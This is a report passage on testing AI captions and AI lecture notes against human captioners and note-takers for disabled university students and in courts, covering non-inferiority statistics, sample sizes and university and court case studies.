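| Help during the video | Average score from memory | Average score with notes open | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI notes | 10.3 | 12.1 | 1.8 |
| Short AI summaries | 13.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| Transcript only | 11.9 | 13.3 | 1.4 |

Students did worst with the full notes, although they liked them best. Mistakes in the notes can't explain the low scores, because the researchers had checked the AI text against the lectures. Students edited 40% of the pieces they took from the short summaries but only 8% of those from the full notes, and some said the full notes let their attention drift. But students reported about the same engagement with all three versions when the researchers asked them directly.

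The experiment had no condition without AI, so it doesn't show that students learn less with AI notes than with their own unaided ones. The videos were short and students took the test right after watching, but students mostly need accommodation notes weeks later, before an exam.

### Students who cannot take notes

The deaf student in the biology course already has a human note-taker, so they miss the encoding benefit of writing notes with or without the software. The result from Chen and colleagues is therefore no reason to prefer a human note-taker for this student. The notes matter here for storage, and the full AI notes did no worse than the others, since opening them raised scores by 1.8 points, compared with 1.4. The choice should depend on the point-list result and the delivery time.

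The student with ADHD, by contrast, uses slides and a recorder and still writes their own notes. Replacing the slides and recorder with full AI notes could take away that writing, which is the part of the work that helps most. Short summaries might suit this student better. One participant in the experiment admitted to "zoning out" with the full notes but used the short summaries to catch up on passages they had missed. The paper doesn't say whether any participant had ADHD, so this is a reason to try short summaries with the student but doesn't show that they work.

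A university shouldn't use the experiment to refuse AI notes to a disabled student who wants them. Classmates can run the same software on their own laptops, and no one stops them in order to preserve what they would learn by taking their own notes. It would be better to offer the summaries alongside the slides and recorder, and let the student drop whatever doesn't help.

None of these studies compared AI notes with a human note-taker's notes for disabled students, and none tested summaries with people who have cognitive disabilities. Universities that are already replacing note-takers can't tell from the medical results whether AI notes work as well for disabled students, so they need to run their own trial. After the markers finish, students who use notes as an accommodation can revise from the human notes for some sessions and the AI notes for others, then answer exam-style questions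 a week or more later. For each session, half the students should get the human notes and half the AI notes, as in the caption trial.

A summary for someone with an intellectual disability or a brain injury needs a different list. The summary may itself be the accommodation, such as a plain version of a letter about a benefit, and it has to be short, so it will leave out most of the original. The list should therefore contain only what the person has to know or do. It might have four points, all essential, such as the deadline for replying and what happens if they miss it. The evaluator then asks the person to explain the letter in their own words and say what they would do next.

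The evaluator should compare the AI notes or summary with the help the person has now. If a support worker currently reads letters with them, that worker can notice confusion and answer questions, so the evaluator should record how often the person needed either kind of help.

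## Deciding whether the AI service is good enough

The human service and the software will almost never score the same. The university then has to decide how much worse the software can score and still be acceptable, and whether the trial included enough people to rule out a larger shortfall.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In an invented example, 54 deaf and hard of hearing readers try both services on passages from the biology course. They answer 82% of the questions correctly with the captioner and 79% with the software. The gap between the two scores varies from reader to reader, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

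By the usual significance test, a gap of 3 points or more would appear by chance about 15% of the time if the services were equally good. That is well above the customary 5% cutoff, so the university could truthfully report "no significant difference".

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that a non-significant result shows only an absence of evidence for a difference. The services may be alike, or the trial may have been too small to detect a gap. With 12 readers instead of 54, even a 9-point shortfall would not have been significant. If a university counted a non-significant result as a pass, it could approve almost any software by keeping the trial small.

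The same problem affects real caption studies. In *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, 54 deaf and hard of hearing viewers rated how well they understood clips captioned by two companies, Rev and 3Play, and the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.42). Both sets of captions were professionally made and 99% accurate, so they may well be equally good, but the p-value alone can't establish that.

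### How a non-inferiority test works

The evaluator first sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the furthest the AI service can fall short of the human service and still be acceptable to the university. A non-inferiority test then shows whether the trial rules out a larger shortfall.

1. Before the trial, write down the margin and the method of analysis. In this example the margin is 5 points.
2. Subtract each reader's score with the captioner from their score with the software, and average the differences. The average here is −3 points.
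3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The standard error is 15/√54, or about 2.04 points. The interval extends about twice that distance on either side of −3, so it runs from about −7 to +1.
4. Approve the software only if the whole interval lies above −5.

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, describes the same rule in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). Under this rule, software that is exactly 5 points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing.

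| 95% interval, AI minus human | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| −2 to +4 | Good enough |
| −4 to −1 | Good enough, although measurably worse |
| −7 to +1 | Inconclusive |
| −12 to −6 | Not good enough |

The software in the example does not pass, because the data are compatible with a shortfall of 7 points. They are also compatible with no shortfall, so the trial hasn't shown that the software is unacceptable either. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, reports that researchers fairly often present an inconclusive result as support for the new treatment. This seems to be especially common when they describe the treatment as new and the trial has no non-profit funding. A vendor's trial of its own captioning product would meet both conditions.

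Careless testing also makes it easier for the software to pass. If anyone could guess the answers, or if the human captioner never received the vocabulary list, the two services' scores will be closer together. In an ordinary trial this makes it harder to show that the new product is better, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes a poor product look acceptable. Including some passages without captions helps catch questions that are too easy. If readers score nearly as well on those passages as on captioned ones, the questions can't distinguish good captions from bad ones. Readers who give up on one service partway through should stay in the results, because dropping them would hide the service's failure.

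### How many people the test needs

When each person tries both services, the approximate number of people needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (margin − true shortfall)²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the differences, 1.96 sets a 2.5% risk of approving software that is exactly at the margin, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing software that should pass. The protocol for a blood pressure trial, *The antihypertensive efficacy of a quadruple single-pill combination*, uses an equivalent formula for each half of its participants. Axelsson notes that many statisticians recommend 90% power for these trials, which raises the 0.84 to 1.28.

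| True shortfall of the AI service | People needed for 80% power | People needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 95 |
| 2 points | 196 | 263 |
| 3 points | 441 | 591 |
| 4 points | 1,764 | 2,364 |

The number of readers needed rises steeply because the test has to distinguish the software's true shortfall from the margin, and when the software is 3 points worse, only 2 points separate them. With 54 readers, software as good as the captioner would pass about two times in three, and software 3 points worse would pass about one time in six. With the 24 readers planned for the biology course, software as good as the captioner would pass only about one time in three. A panel that small can reveal a large shortfall but can't show that a small one is acceptable.

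Longer quizzes reduce the number of readers needed. If each reader answers 20 questions with each service, luck in the answers alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, compared with 15 in total. Doubling the number of questions would lower the total to about 12 and cut the number of readers needed for a 3-point shortfall from 441 to about 290.

### Who sets the margin

Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, suggest that "acceptable-inferiority trials" would be a more honest name for non-inferiority trials, and say that patients should judge whether the inferiority is acceptable. For captions, the people who read them should judge whether a loss of quality is acceptable.

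Medical researchers have often left patients out of the decision. Attard, Totton and colleagues (2022), in *How do we know a treatment is good enough?*, surveyed the teams behind 41 non-inferiority trials. Of the 24 teams that sought opinions on the margin, only 4 asked patients. But according to *Non-Inferiority Trials*, the share of published trials that cited patients' values to justify the margin rose from 0.3% in 2014 to 20.7% in 2019.

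Patients may also be stricter than researchers. Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023) surveyed 401 people for *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*, and 51% said they would not join a trial that allowed a new drug to be 10% less effective. Those who would join wanted another clear benefit in return.

Willems and colleagues argue that such a benefit has to reach the participants. Captions in every study group, or at a talk announced the day before, would benefit a deaf student. A lower captioning bill benefits the university, so it gives the student no reason to accept worse captions. The trial should also measure the promised benefit, which medical trials often fail to do. If the argument for the software is that it is always available, the evaluator should record how often it was available.

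Few people have an opinion about "5 percentage points", so the evaluator needs to show what that means. Caption readers could look at passages where caption errors led to 2, 5 or 10 more wrong answers in every hundred, and see which questions were affected. Each person then votes privately on how many correct answers they would give up for a specific benefit, and the group discusses the results and votes again. Students who already use CART should have the most say, because they would lose it.

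The margin also has an upper limit, regardless of any vote. Axelsson describes a common guideline that the margin should be no more than half the smallest plausible benefit of the standard treatment over a minimal alternative. If readers did better with the captioner than with no captions by somewhere between 16 and 32 points, the margin could be at most 8. A larger margin might lead to the approval of software that loses most of the student's benefit from captioning. Since the law compares the student with hearing classmates, the margin should be even smaller if a gap between them remains with the captioner.

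Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results. In the example, an evaluator who moved it from 5 points to 8 after the trial would turn an inconclusive result into a pass. The EMA strongly discourages such changes because nobody can convincingly show that the data didn't prompt them. A disability office can avoid this problem by publishing the margin and the reasons for it before the first session.

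### When too few people are available

A campus may have only five deaf students who use live captions, and almost no university could assemble a panel of several hundred. A university can instead test the service repeatedly with one person, share a trial with other universities, or accept that it will remain unsure whether the service is good enough.

In what doctors call an N-of-1 trial, one person switches between two treatments several times in random order, and the results apply to that person. *Exploring the Efficacy of Assistive Technology on the Quality of Occupational Performance* (Bjørnskov, Mortenson and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test an adjustable chair for people who have trouble standing while they do housework. Six people each did the same household tasks with and without the chair in five home sessions. One moved measurably better with it and the other five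 showed no clear difference, but several found the work less tiring. The team recommends assessing each user individually and following up over time.

A student could do the same with captions. In each class, a coin toss decides which service the student reads in the first half, and they switch at the break. As in the classroom trial described earlier, the captioner keeps working, and someone records the student's answers, effort and missed turns in discussion after each half. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) warns about trends over time and effects that carry over from one treatment to the next. Here, the student learns the vocabulary over the term, and good captions in the first half may make the second half easier to follow. The coin toss keeps either effect from consistently favouring one service.

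One student's quiz scores can't reliably show a 5-point difference. With 20 classes and five questions in each half, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 12 points either way. The quiz would reveal a serious failure, but the university will probably learn more from the student's ratings and the missed turns in discussion.

Evaluators can also combine many such trials. *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies* (Carrozzo, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which about 60 people were enough for 80% power when each went through both treatments three times. A trial needed up to 300 people if each went through both treatments only once, and 600 or more if each had only one treatment. The simulations tested for a difference rather than for non-inferiority, and the repeated design takes far more of each participant's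 time.

If eight universities pooled their results, with nine readers each, they would have 72 people, just enough if the services are truly equal. They would have to agree in advance on the product, its settings, the questions, the scoring rules and the margin. They would also have to publish every result, because Axelsson warns that combined results mislead if some trials go unreported. MITRE's 2024 working group on telephone captions, which included captioning companies and deaf advocates, unanimously recommended a shared public test method and the same acceptance thresholds for people and software. Each university would still need to check the service in its own rooms and with its own speakers.

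If the trial is still inconclusive, the student should keep the human service. The university chose the change and would save money from it, while a student who follows a course through bad captions can't retake it for free. A public university in the US would also usually have to prove that its substitute is effective, and an inconclusive trial would help it little if the student objected.

### Does this favour the existing service?

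A critic could say that the human captioner has never had to pass such a test. Software that is just as good, or only slightly worse, may fail the test because too few people volunteer, and this could happen almost every time because deaf people are a small group. Willems and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where they write that too narrow a margin can unfairly protect existing treatments and the companies that sell them, and prolong burdens that patients could have avoided.

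The objection would be strong if universities applied this test to events with no captioner. But at those events, AI captions should be compared with no captions, and a small trial can detect that much larger difference.

It is weaker where a captioner is already in the room. In the invented example, the same interval shows that the captioner is at most about 1 point worse than the software, so the captioner would easily pass if the test were reversed. The data favor the captioner, so a university that treated the services as equal would be acting on the less likely possibility. The test limits only what a university may impose, so a student who has tried both and prefers the software can switch right away, whatever the panel found.

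### One person's case

Even if the AI service clearly passes for the group, it may not be good enough for a particular reader. In the example, the true effect of switching varies between readers with a standard deviation of about 8 points, after removing chance variation in quiz scores. Suppose a very large trial found an average shortfall of only 1 point, which would easily pass. If the effects follow a bell curve, nearly a third of readers would still lose more than 5 points by switching, and nearly a quarter would gain more than 5.

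TDIforAccess' *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024), from a group of organisations for deaf and hard of hearing people, criticises average accuracy figures for the same reason. The organisations argue that regulators need to know who gets which errors, and in what circumstances.

The group result is useful for deciding whether to buy a product and which students to offer it to, but the decision to remove a student's captioner should depend on that student's own classroom trial.

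### Limits for the worst minutes and critical errors

A good average can also hide short failures, so the university should set separate limits that a high comprehension score can't offset. For the biology course, the students and the disability office might agree on these before the test:

- No session may have more than one minute in which a quarter of the words are missing or wrong, unless the captioner did equally badly in that minute.
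- The software may not reverse a safety warning, or get a dose or deadline wrong, in any sampled session.
- The captions must carry the meaning of at least nine in ten sentences spoken by the student who stutters.

Requiring zero critical errors is a weak test when the sample is small, because a service with a true error rate of 1% could still get through 300 items without an error. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 items without an error, or some 40 hours of ordinary class. The evaluator can collect them faster by having several people read lists of warnings, numbers and dates aloud in the lab with the equipment running. The captioner should caption a sample of the same lists. No live captions are reliable enough for the most dangerous instructions, so the instructor should also write those on the board.

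The list of limits should stay short, because each extra limit gives a good service another chance to fail through bad luck. The university doesn't have to switch even if the service meets every limit. Similarly, the EMA says that passing a non-inferiority test doesn't automatically lead to a medicine's approval.

### Four possible outcomes

The university can reach different decisions for different classes, and for different students in the same class.

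| Outcome | When it fits | In the biology course |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the human | The software passes the group test, every limit and the student's own trial | Perhaps lectures by one speaker |
| Supplement the human | The software is better than nothing but hasn't matched the human | Talks at short notice, or days when the captioner is ill |
| AI with human correction | A trained person can fix most of the serious errors in time | Perhaps seminars, after a test |
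| Keep the human | The software fails a limit, or the result is inconclusive and the student wants the human | Labs |

The software would fail in the lab on the invented scores given earlier, because it got four negations wrong in 80 minutes.

Telephone captioning offers a precedent for supplementing human captioners with AI. In 2021 the US company ClearCaptions told the FCC that it would start using automatic captions in a "limited overflow role", for calls that came in when all its human assistants were busy. It planned to caption more calls automatically as it became more comfortable with the quality. In March 2026 the FCC authorised the company to use both people and software for another five years (*Grant of Certification for ClearCaptions, LLC*, 2026).

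A university that supplements human captioners with automatic captions risks gradually losing the human service. Automatic captions cost less, so if the university pays for both from one budget, it may book fewer captioners each year without ever deciding to replace them. The FCC faced this problem with telephone captions. Its *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) set separate payment formulas for calls with and without a human assistant, so that providers would have a reason to keep offering both. A disability office could likewise keep a separate budget for captioners and publish the number of hours it books.

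Human correction needs its own reader trial, because the only recent evidence comes from untrained volunteers. If correcting takes as much skill as CART captioning, the university may save little money.

### Checks after the switch

A trial tests one version of a product in one term. Lecturers and rooms change, and vendors update their models, so the university has to keep checking the service after the trial.

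Every two weeks, somebody scores two ten-minute passages from a randomly chosen session, using the same rules and limits as in the trial. The staff who run the captions shouldn't know in advance which session will be chosen. Six sessions a term are too few to detect a small decline, but they would probably reveal a broken microphone or a new lecturer whom the software handles badly. A critical error in any sample should prompt a review that day.

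A deaf student usually can't prove that a caption was wrong but can tell when the text stops making sense, and TDIforAccess argues that users are best placed to notice this as it happens. One report, even without proof, should be enough to bring back the captioner for the next class while the university investigates. Some wrong captions still make sense, so lecturers and hearing classmates also need a way to report errors, and a low number of complaints doesn't prove that the captions are good.

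TDIforAccess and its partners asked the FCC to let callers switch from automatic captions to a human assistant during a call. Some companies objected that the choice would confuse older users, or that every provider would have to set up its own call centre. One already had software that switched calls to an assistant when it predicted that the automatic captions would be poor. TDIforAccess replied that callers can decide for themselves, and another company said it was willing to supply assistants to the other providers. A university could arrange something similar by paying a captioning agency to keep a remote captioner on call and setting up the audio link before class. It should test the arrangement without warning a few times a term and record how many minutes the captioner takes to join. It can also use requests to switch to identify rooms and speakers that the software handles badly.

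The contract should require the vendor to notify the university of every new model and keep the old one available until the university has tested the replacement. The evaluator runs the saved recordings through the new model and applies the original limits. If the errors are of the same kinds and no more frequent, this test may be enough. Otherwise, the university should run a new trial with readers, starting with the students whose speech or needs differ most from the average.

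Each new version of the software should be compared with the human captioner's results, not with the previous version's. Suppose the test allows a drop of up to 5 points. This year's software is 4 points worse than the captioner and passes, and next year's version is 4 points worse than this year's and passes too. The student is now 8 points worse off than with the captioner. Axelsson calls this gradual decline "technocreep". The university should keep the captions and scores from the first trial, with the consent of everyone recorded, so that it can still make the comparison if it no longer employs a captioner.

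Approval should also expire. The FCC requires captioned telephone companies to report every year and renew their certification after five years, and may inspect them without notice. An AI captioning product may change several times a year, so a university would do better to reconsider its approval annually, with the students who use the captions taking part.

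## AI captions and notes in universities

Universities have replaced human note-takers much more readily than human captioners. Several disability offices now offer software first and assign a note-taker only in particular cases. Others still book a human captioner when a deaf student needs live text. None of the universities described here seems to have published a test of its software against the people it replaced. They have mostly published their reasons for switching and the number of people using the software.

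Most of these offices bought Genio, formerly known as Glean. It records the audio in class and marks the place in the recording whenever the student enters a note. After class it produces a transcript and can generate an outline. The student still has to start the recording, mark what matters and work through the material later. The University of Iowa built its own tool, which writes finished notes without any work by the student.

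### Iowa's Note Depot

Mike Venzon, who directs Iowa's disability office, explains in the University of Iowa's *A university-developed notetaking platform is helping instructors meet hundreds of class notes* (2026) that students with a notes accommodation should get notes comparable to those they would take if their disability didn't interfere. Accommodation requests at Iowa rose from 257 in 2008 to 826 in 2024, and instructors found it slow to pass volunteers' notes to students anonymously. Note Depot lets student note-takers upload notes directly, and it also generates AI notes from recorded lectures. Miller and Espey (2026), in *Note Depot*, set out the steps for the AI notes:

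1. Panopto, the lecture-recording system, and Speechmatics, a speech recognition company, produce a transcript.
2. An OpenAI model edits the transcript. It removes fillers such as "um" and replaces words that don't seem to fit the course with likelier ones, such as technical terms or the instructor's name.
3. An OpenAI model writes the notes from the edited transcript, as a bulleted list and as an outline.
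4. The edited transcript replaces the original in Panopto.

The editing step probably corrects many recognition errors, but it could also replace an unusual word that the lecturer said. The notes and the transcript would then agree, and a student could find the mistake only by checking the recording. Instructors can keep the recordings private, and the University of Iowa (2026) announced in September that they can remove the video links from the notes. They can also turn off transcripts, which would leave the student with nothing to check the notes against.

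Instructors can correct the notes before students see them, but they don't have to. The University of Iowa's instructor guide explains how to release notes automatically as soon as they are ready. It also warns that instructors must edit the bulleted and outline versions separately, so an instructor who corrects a deadline in one may leave the wrong date in the other.

Susan Wagner Cook, who used the tool in a psychology course with 233 students, reviewed the notes and called them a good representation of the lectures. Cook occasionally deleted announcements that seemed unnecessary. This account is the closest thing to published evidence of the notes' quality, but it comes from an instructor who already knew the material rather than a student who needed the notes.

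| | Pilot, from spring 2025 | Fall 2025 | Academic year 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | 17 | 92 | 207 |
| Students with access | 1,663 | 6,041 | About 15,000 enrolments |
| AI notes | 1,228 | 4,998 | About 12,000 |
| Notes from student note-takers | Not published | 191 | 491 |
| Accommodations met | 29 | 314 | 585 |

None of these figures measures quality. The growth in courses suggests that instructors find the tool useful, and the number of AI notes shows that it runs reliably. Iowa doesn't explain what it counts as "accommodations met", so that figure could mean only that disabled students with the accommodation had access to notes, whether or not the notes were any good.

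Accommodations make up only about 4% of the enrolments, so Note Depot is mainly a study aid for everyone. One benefit for disabled students is that nobody can tell who has an accommodation when the whole class gets the notes.

The University of Iowa tells students in its guide that the AI notes are sometimes inaccurate, and asks them to click "Helpful" or "Unhelpful" and to report errors to the instructor. It doesn't seem to have published this feedback, which would miss most omissions anyway. But it could easily run the point-list test described earlier, because it may already have the notes to compare. A single class meeting can have AI notes and up to five sets from student note-takers.

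### Why other universities dropped peer note-takers

Disability offices usually say they could not find enough good note-takers. Columbia College Chicago paid its peer note-takers $100 per class, but fewer and fewer came forward, according to The Columbia Chronicle's *Online AI tool replaces peer notetakers at Columbia*. UW-Milwaukee says it struggled every semester to find note-takers, and that their notes were often of questionable quality. It also wanted students to practise taking their own notes, since they won't have a note-taker at work.

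The University of British Columbia's *Instructor FAQs on Genio* calls peer note-taking outdated and argues that software gives students more privacy and dignity because they no longer depend on non-disabled classmates. Those are good reasons for a student to choose Genio, but they don't show that the student will learn as much from it as from a classmate's notes.

Tracy Blanchard, the disability director at Louisiana State University, told The Reveille, a student newspaper, that volunteers' notes had been inconsistent and late, and that key subjects had too few volunteers. The office switched to Glean after a summer pilot that Blanchard called successful, though the newspaper reported no figures from it. Blanchard said many students now felt less anxious about missing something. But Brandon Facey, a computer science student, found that Glean couldn't capture diagrams on the board. When Facey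 asked for a peer note-taker, the office replied that it now reserved them mainly for deaf or blind students.

Catherine Jacquet, a history professor at LSU, usually had several peer note-takers in classes of more than 100, and students often said the system worked well. A shortage of volunteers in small, specialised courses is therefore a weak reason to stop using them in large ones. Queen's University offers Genio alongside its own volunteer note service, according to its *Genio Faculty FAQs*.

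In January 2025, Wellesley College's disability office asked students to try Glean before requesting a student note-taker. Courtney Mulligan, the office's director, told The Wellesley News (2025) that nobody had opened any of the notes in 54 of the 168 classes with note-takers the previous term. Mulligan took this as a sign that the system was failing. The office also had a tight budget.

But students did open notes in the other 114 classes. Some of the unopened notes may have been late or poor, and some students may have wanted them only for days when their disability was worse. The figure also doesn't cover Glean, so to compare the two, the college would need to know how many Glean recordings students go back to. When the office began tracking use of the AI notes, one student leader said it felt like surveillance. Another argued that an accommodation shouldn't depend on how often a student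 uses it, and suspected that the college didn't want to pay note-takers.

In *AI as an Academic Accommodation for Students with Disabilities*, Sidorkin (2025) reports that the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, cut the number of classes needing a peer note-taker by 85% after it introduced Glean in 2022. This greatly reduced the need to recruit note-takers, but it isn't evidence that students were better served, because an office that refused to assign note-takers could produce the same figure.

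Vendors supply much of the remaining evidence. UBC tells instructors that Genio scores higher than Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and ElevenLabs on accuracy benchmarks, but gives no error rates and doesn't describe the recordings. UBC adds in the same answer that students shouldn't rely on Genio for transcription alone. UW-Milwaukee links to a Genio survey of 1,000 users who reported less stress and better grades, but a survey of people who use the product can't show how they would have done with a note-taker.

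### A student who could not remember to press record

Accurate software can still fail, as a complaint against the State University of New York at New Paltz shows. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary of the case, the university had given a student the software Glean, but the student's disabilities affected memory, so the student could not remember to start recording at the beginning of class. The student's parent complained to the U.S. Department of Education that the university had refused a request for written class notes.

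The U.S. Department of Education's civil-rights office settled the complaint in May 2023 without finishing its investigation, so it did not find that the university had broken the law. In the agreement, New Paltz promised to consider whether the student needed an alternative to Glean. It eventually provided an in-class note-taker. The settlement doesn't bind other universities, and no published decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to address AI notes or captions at a university.

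Any accuracy test would have missed this problem, because the evaluator would have started the recording. Students in a trial of Genio therefore have to operate it themselves, and a class they forget to record should count as a class without notes.

### When instructors refuse to be recorded

In August 2025 Gabrielle Place, a sociology student at Concordia University in Montreal, asked for note-taking support. According to The Link's *Concordia’s AI note-taker draws faculty and student concern*, the disability office offered her Genio, an AI note-taker, if she thought it would work. Place agreed to let the office ask her instructors for consent, and all of them declined. The office suggested that she negotiate with them herself, but she didn't want to because she feared conflict. She got a human note-taker shortly after a meeting on September 22.

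Concordia spokesperson Julie Fortier told The Link that the university "did not shift from human notetakers to Genio" and has no plan to do so. She said the office employs 72 students, most of them as note-takers or transcribers. Place, however, said the office had told her that it had switched. Both accounts could be partly true if Concordia kept its note-takers but offered software first to students who made new requests.

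Instructors refused or objected for several reasons. Christopher Hurl, who taught Place, worried about students' privacy and about a company training AI models on lectures. At LSU, Jacquet feared that students would stop speaking openly about difficult subjects. UBC says a contract forbids Genio to train models on recordings. UMass Amherst's *Addressing Common Faculty Concerns Regarding Genio and Class Recordings* points out that any student with a device could record a lecture secretly. Refusing Genio therefore mostly prevents recording by disabled students who asked permission.

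Universities also differ in how freely instructors can refuse a tool. At UMass Amherst, instructors can opt out but must then help find another way to meet the student's need, such as sharing their lecture notes. UBC allows exceptions only rarely. UW-Milwaukee quotes federal guidance that an instructor may not forbid an aid if doing so limits the student's participation. The same product could therefore give a student notes in every class at one university and in none at another. An evaluator who recruits only willing lecturers would miss this difference, so the trial should report how many of a student's instructors refused.

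Anna Sheftel, who heads a school at Concordia, said she couldn't announce a recording without violating the privacy of the student who needed it. UBC encourages instructors to state in every syllabus that students with accommodations may record lectures, so the class knows that recording is possible but not who is doing it.

### What students miss in discussion classes

Concordia students who use Genio must sign an agreement to stop recording while classmates speak. Victoria University in Australia requires students to stop recording during interactive class discussions, according to its *Genio Notes conditions of use*. These rules protect classmates who didn't agree to be recorded, but they leave gaps in the notes.

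Suppose a biology seminar contains 20 points worth noting, and students make 8 of them. If only the lecturer is recorded, software that captures 95% of the points in its recording would keep an average of 11.4 of the other 12, or 57% of the full list. The same software would score 95% in a laboratory test on a complete recording. Some of the lecturer's points would also make little sense alone, such as "Yes, and that is why it fails in the second case" without the question that prompted it. A human note-taker could write down a classmate's argument without recording anyone's voice.

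The student must also stop and restart the recording whenever the speaker changes, while trying to follow the discussion. A student with ADHD might well find that harder than taking notes. Sheftel called it an unreasonable burden and would rather record the class herself, so she could pause when someone shared something personal.

At UBC and UW-Milwaukee, the instructor can ask the whole class to stop taking notes during a sensitive discussion, and students pause their recordings too. UBC adds that instructors shouldn't assess anyone on that material. Both universities' rules are fairer than Concordia's, which lets classmates keep writing while the disabled student's recording is paused. A university with a rule like Concordia's probably needs to provide a person to take notes during the pauses.

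An evaluator should therefore run the software under the rules students actually have to follow.

### Live captions

Several universities keep human captioners for formal accommodations. The University of Georgia's *Live Captions* tells staff to use human captioners when deaf or hard of hearing participants need captions as an accommodation, and for important events or technical material. Stanford's Office of Accessible Education tells instructors not to replace CART with automatic captions, notes or transcripts unless the student agrees. UC Davis adds machine captions to every uploaded video but uses professional captioning for deaf and hard of hearing students.

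The University of New Mexico's *Professional Captioning vs Auto-Captioning* requires staff to honour any request for professional captions and says that automatic captions are not an accommodation under the ADA. That overstates the law, which doesn't exclude software, but in practice the rule spares students a dispute over whether automatic captions are good enough.

American University does not accept AI captions as a replacement for human ones, but it allows a captioner to correct AI captions live. These policies don't seem to be based on published tests of the universities' own captions. If the software improves enough, a rule that always treats human captions as better could disadvantage students who would prefer AI captions, which is a good reason to let students choose, as Stanford does.

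Ohio State's *Live Captioning* permits automatic captions at many online events. It excludes events with more than 200 expected attendees, events that convey critical legal, financial or medical information, require prompt action or focus on disability, and events where organisers know that participants need captions. Organisers who use automatic captions must tell people how to request a human captioner at least 15 business days beforehand and must pay for any they request. Human captions generally cost $90 to $180 an hour. This arrangement puts money towards captioning for people who ask, but someone who hears about an event the day before may get only automatic captions.

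The University of Florida's *Live Captioning Services* (2026) doesn't state whether a person or software produces the text. Students should know which they are getting before they accept the service. Instructors must tell the disability office if a course includes discussion, so that the office can consider more microphones or a rule that one person speaks at a time.

Some students at the University of California, Irvine already relied on automatic live text. The disability centre offered Genio and Otter.ai, which labels speakers as it transcribes, until it let its Otter licence expire and made Genio its only supported transcription tool on January 30, 2026. In New University's *UCI Disability Services Center transitions to Genio Notes* (2026), Alyson Yin, a doctoral student who had used the centre's services for four or five years, said that Genio's text ran together without speaker names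 or punctuation, and that hard of hearing students might have no other way to tell who was speaking.

Somphone Eno, who manages assistive technology at the centre, replied that Genio had added speaker labels and scrolling captions and was now the better product. Neither feature appeared when Yin demonstrated the software to the student newspaper. The centre had advertised Genio's live captions in an email to students, but said on its website that the transcript was not created in real time. Yin and the centre may have been using different versions or settings. Running the two products side by side in one seminar would have resolved the disagreement.

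Eno called the change "fiscally responsible" and was surprised by the complaints. That spring, the centre faced the end of temporary funding for disability services across the University of California. Yin wished the centre had asked students first. Irvine had replaced one program with another and removed no human service, but students who relied on Otter could lose both live access and the names of speakers.

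### Who pays for the software in England

In England, a government grant called Disabled Students' Allowance pays for some students' note-taking software. The Department for Education's consultation *Assistive software funded through Disabled Students' Allowance* (2026) proposes to fund note-taking and captioning software only in exceptional circumstances, because free or built-in tools would suit "the vast majority" of students who now receive it. The department reviewed what the free products offer but reported no trial with disabled students. The change would apply only to new students, and the department planned to respond to the consultation in autumn 2026.

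*Students ‘may drop out’ if disability support grants cut back* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the British Assistive Technology Association opposed the plan and that more than 9,000 people signed its petition. The allowance already excludes captions for teaching, which the department considers the university's responsibility. If free note-taking tools prove inadequate, universities would probably face more requests for human note-takers or have to buy better software themselves.

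## AI transcription in courts

Courts use speech recognition mainly for the written record and for judges' and lawyers' notes. Errors in this text can harm people who never asked for it and may never see it. For example, a witness with dysarthria gives evidence once, and an appeal judge may later know that evidence only from the transcript.

Live captions for a deaf party, juror or witness are an accommodation, so a court has to test them with deaf readers, measure their delay and compare them with a CART captioner's. Testing a written record means checking that the text matches the audio for every speaker, and delay hardly matters.

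| Where | What the software produces | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Searchable text of court recordings | Judges and court staff |
| UK Immigration and Asylum Chamber | Live transcript and case notes | Judges |
| Crown Court study, England and Wales | Full transcripts of hearings | Victims and others who request them |
| One trial at Southwark Crown Court, London | Notes of the evidence | Six barristers |
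| Texas | Transcripts of testimony taken before trial | Lawyers, and judges if a dispute arises |
| UK social work | Records and summaries of meetings | Social workers and family courts |

None of these projects provides live captions for a deaf person. But the immigration software already transcribes speech as people talk, so a court could easily show the screen to a deaf party and treat the text as captions. A judge who heard the witness and can replay the audio may work safely with text that would mislead someone who has only the transcript.

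### The Irish test

The Irish Courts Service has published more about accuracy than the other courts described here. Its DAR AI Assistant turns audio recordings of hearings into text that staff can search. The service worried that accents, dialects and "localisms" would cause transcription errors, so it tested the €170,000 system on recordings from courthouses across the country. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), people checked more than 30,000 words and found 585 word errors, and the service reported a word error rate of 2.2%.

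Those figures don't quite agree. In 30,000 words, 585 errors is a rate of 1.95%, and more words would make it lower. A rate of 2.2% would imply about 26,600 words. The service may have averaged the rates of separate recordings instead of pooling all the words, or the 585 may leave out one type of error. The difference is too small to matter in judging the software, but the service should publish the counts of wrong, missing and added words so that others can check the rate.

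Poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. That is encouraging because courts can buy better microphones. The Courts Service already has a separate project to modernise its sound equipment, and also plans to add custom dictionaries for local expressions.

TheStory.ie mentions no disabled speakers in the sample, and a low average error rate could hide poor results for one. If a witness with dysarthria spoke 300 of the 30,000 words and the software got half of them wrong, that witness would account for 150 of the 585 errors, and the overall rate would still be 1.95%. If the sample had no such witness, the test provides no evidence about how the software handles one, and good results on regional accents can't substitute for that evidence.

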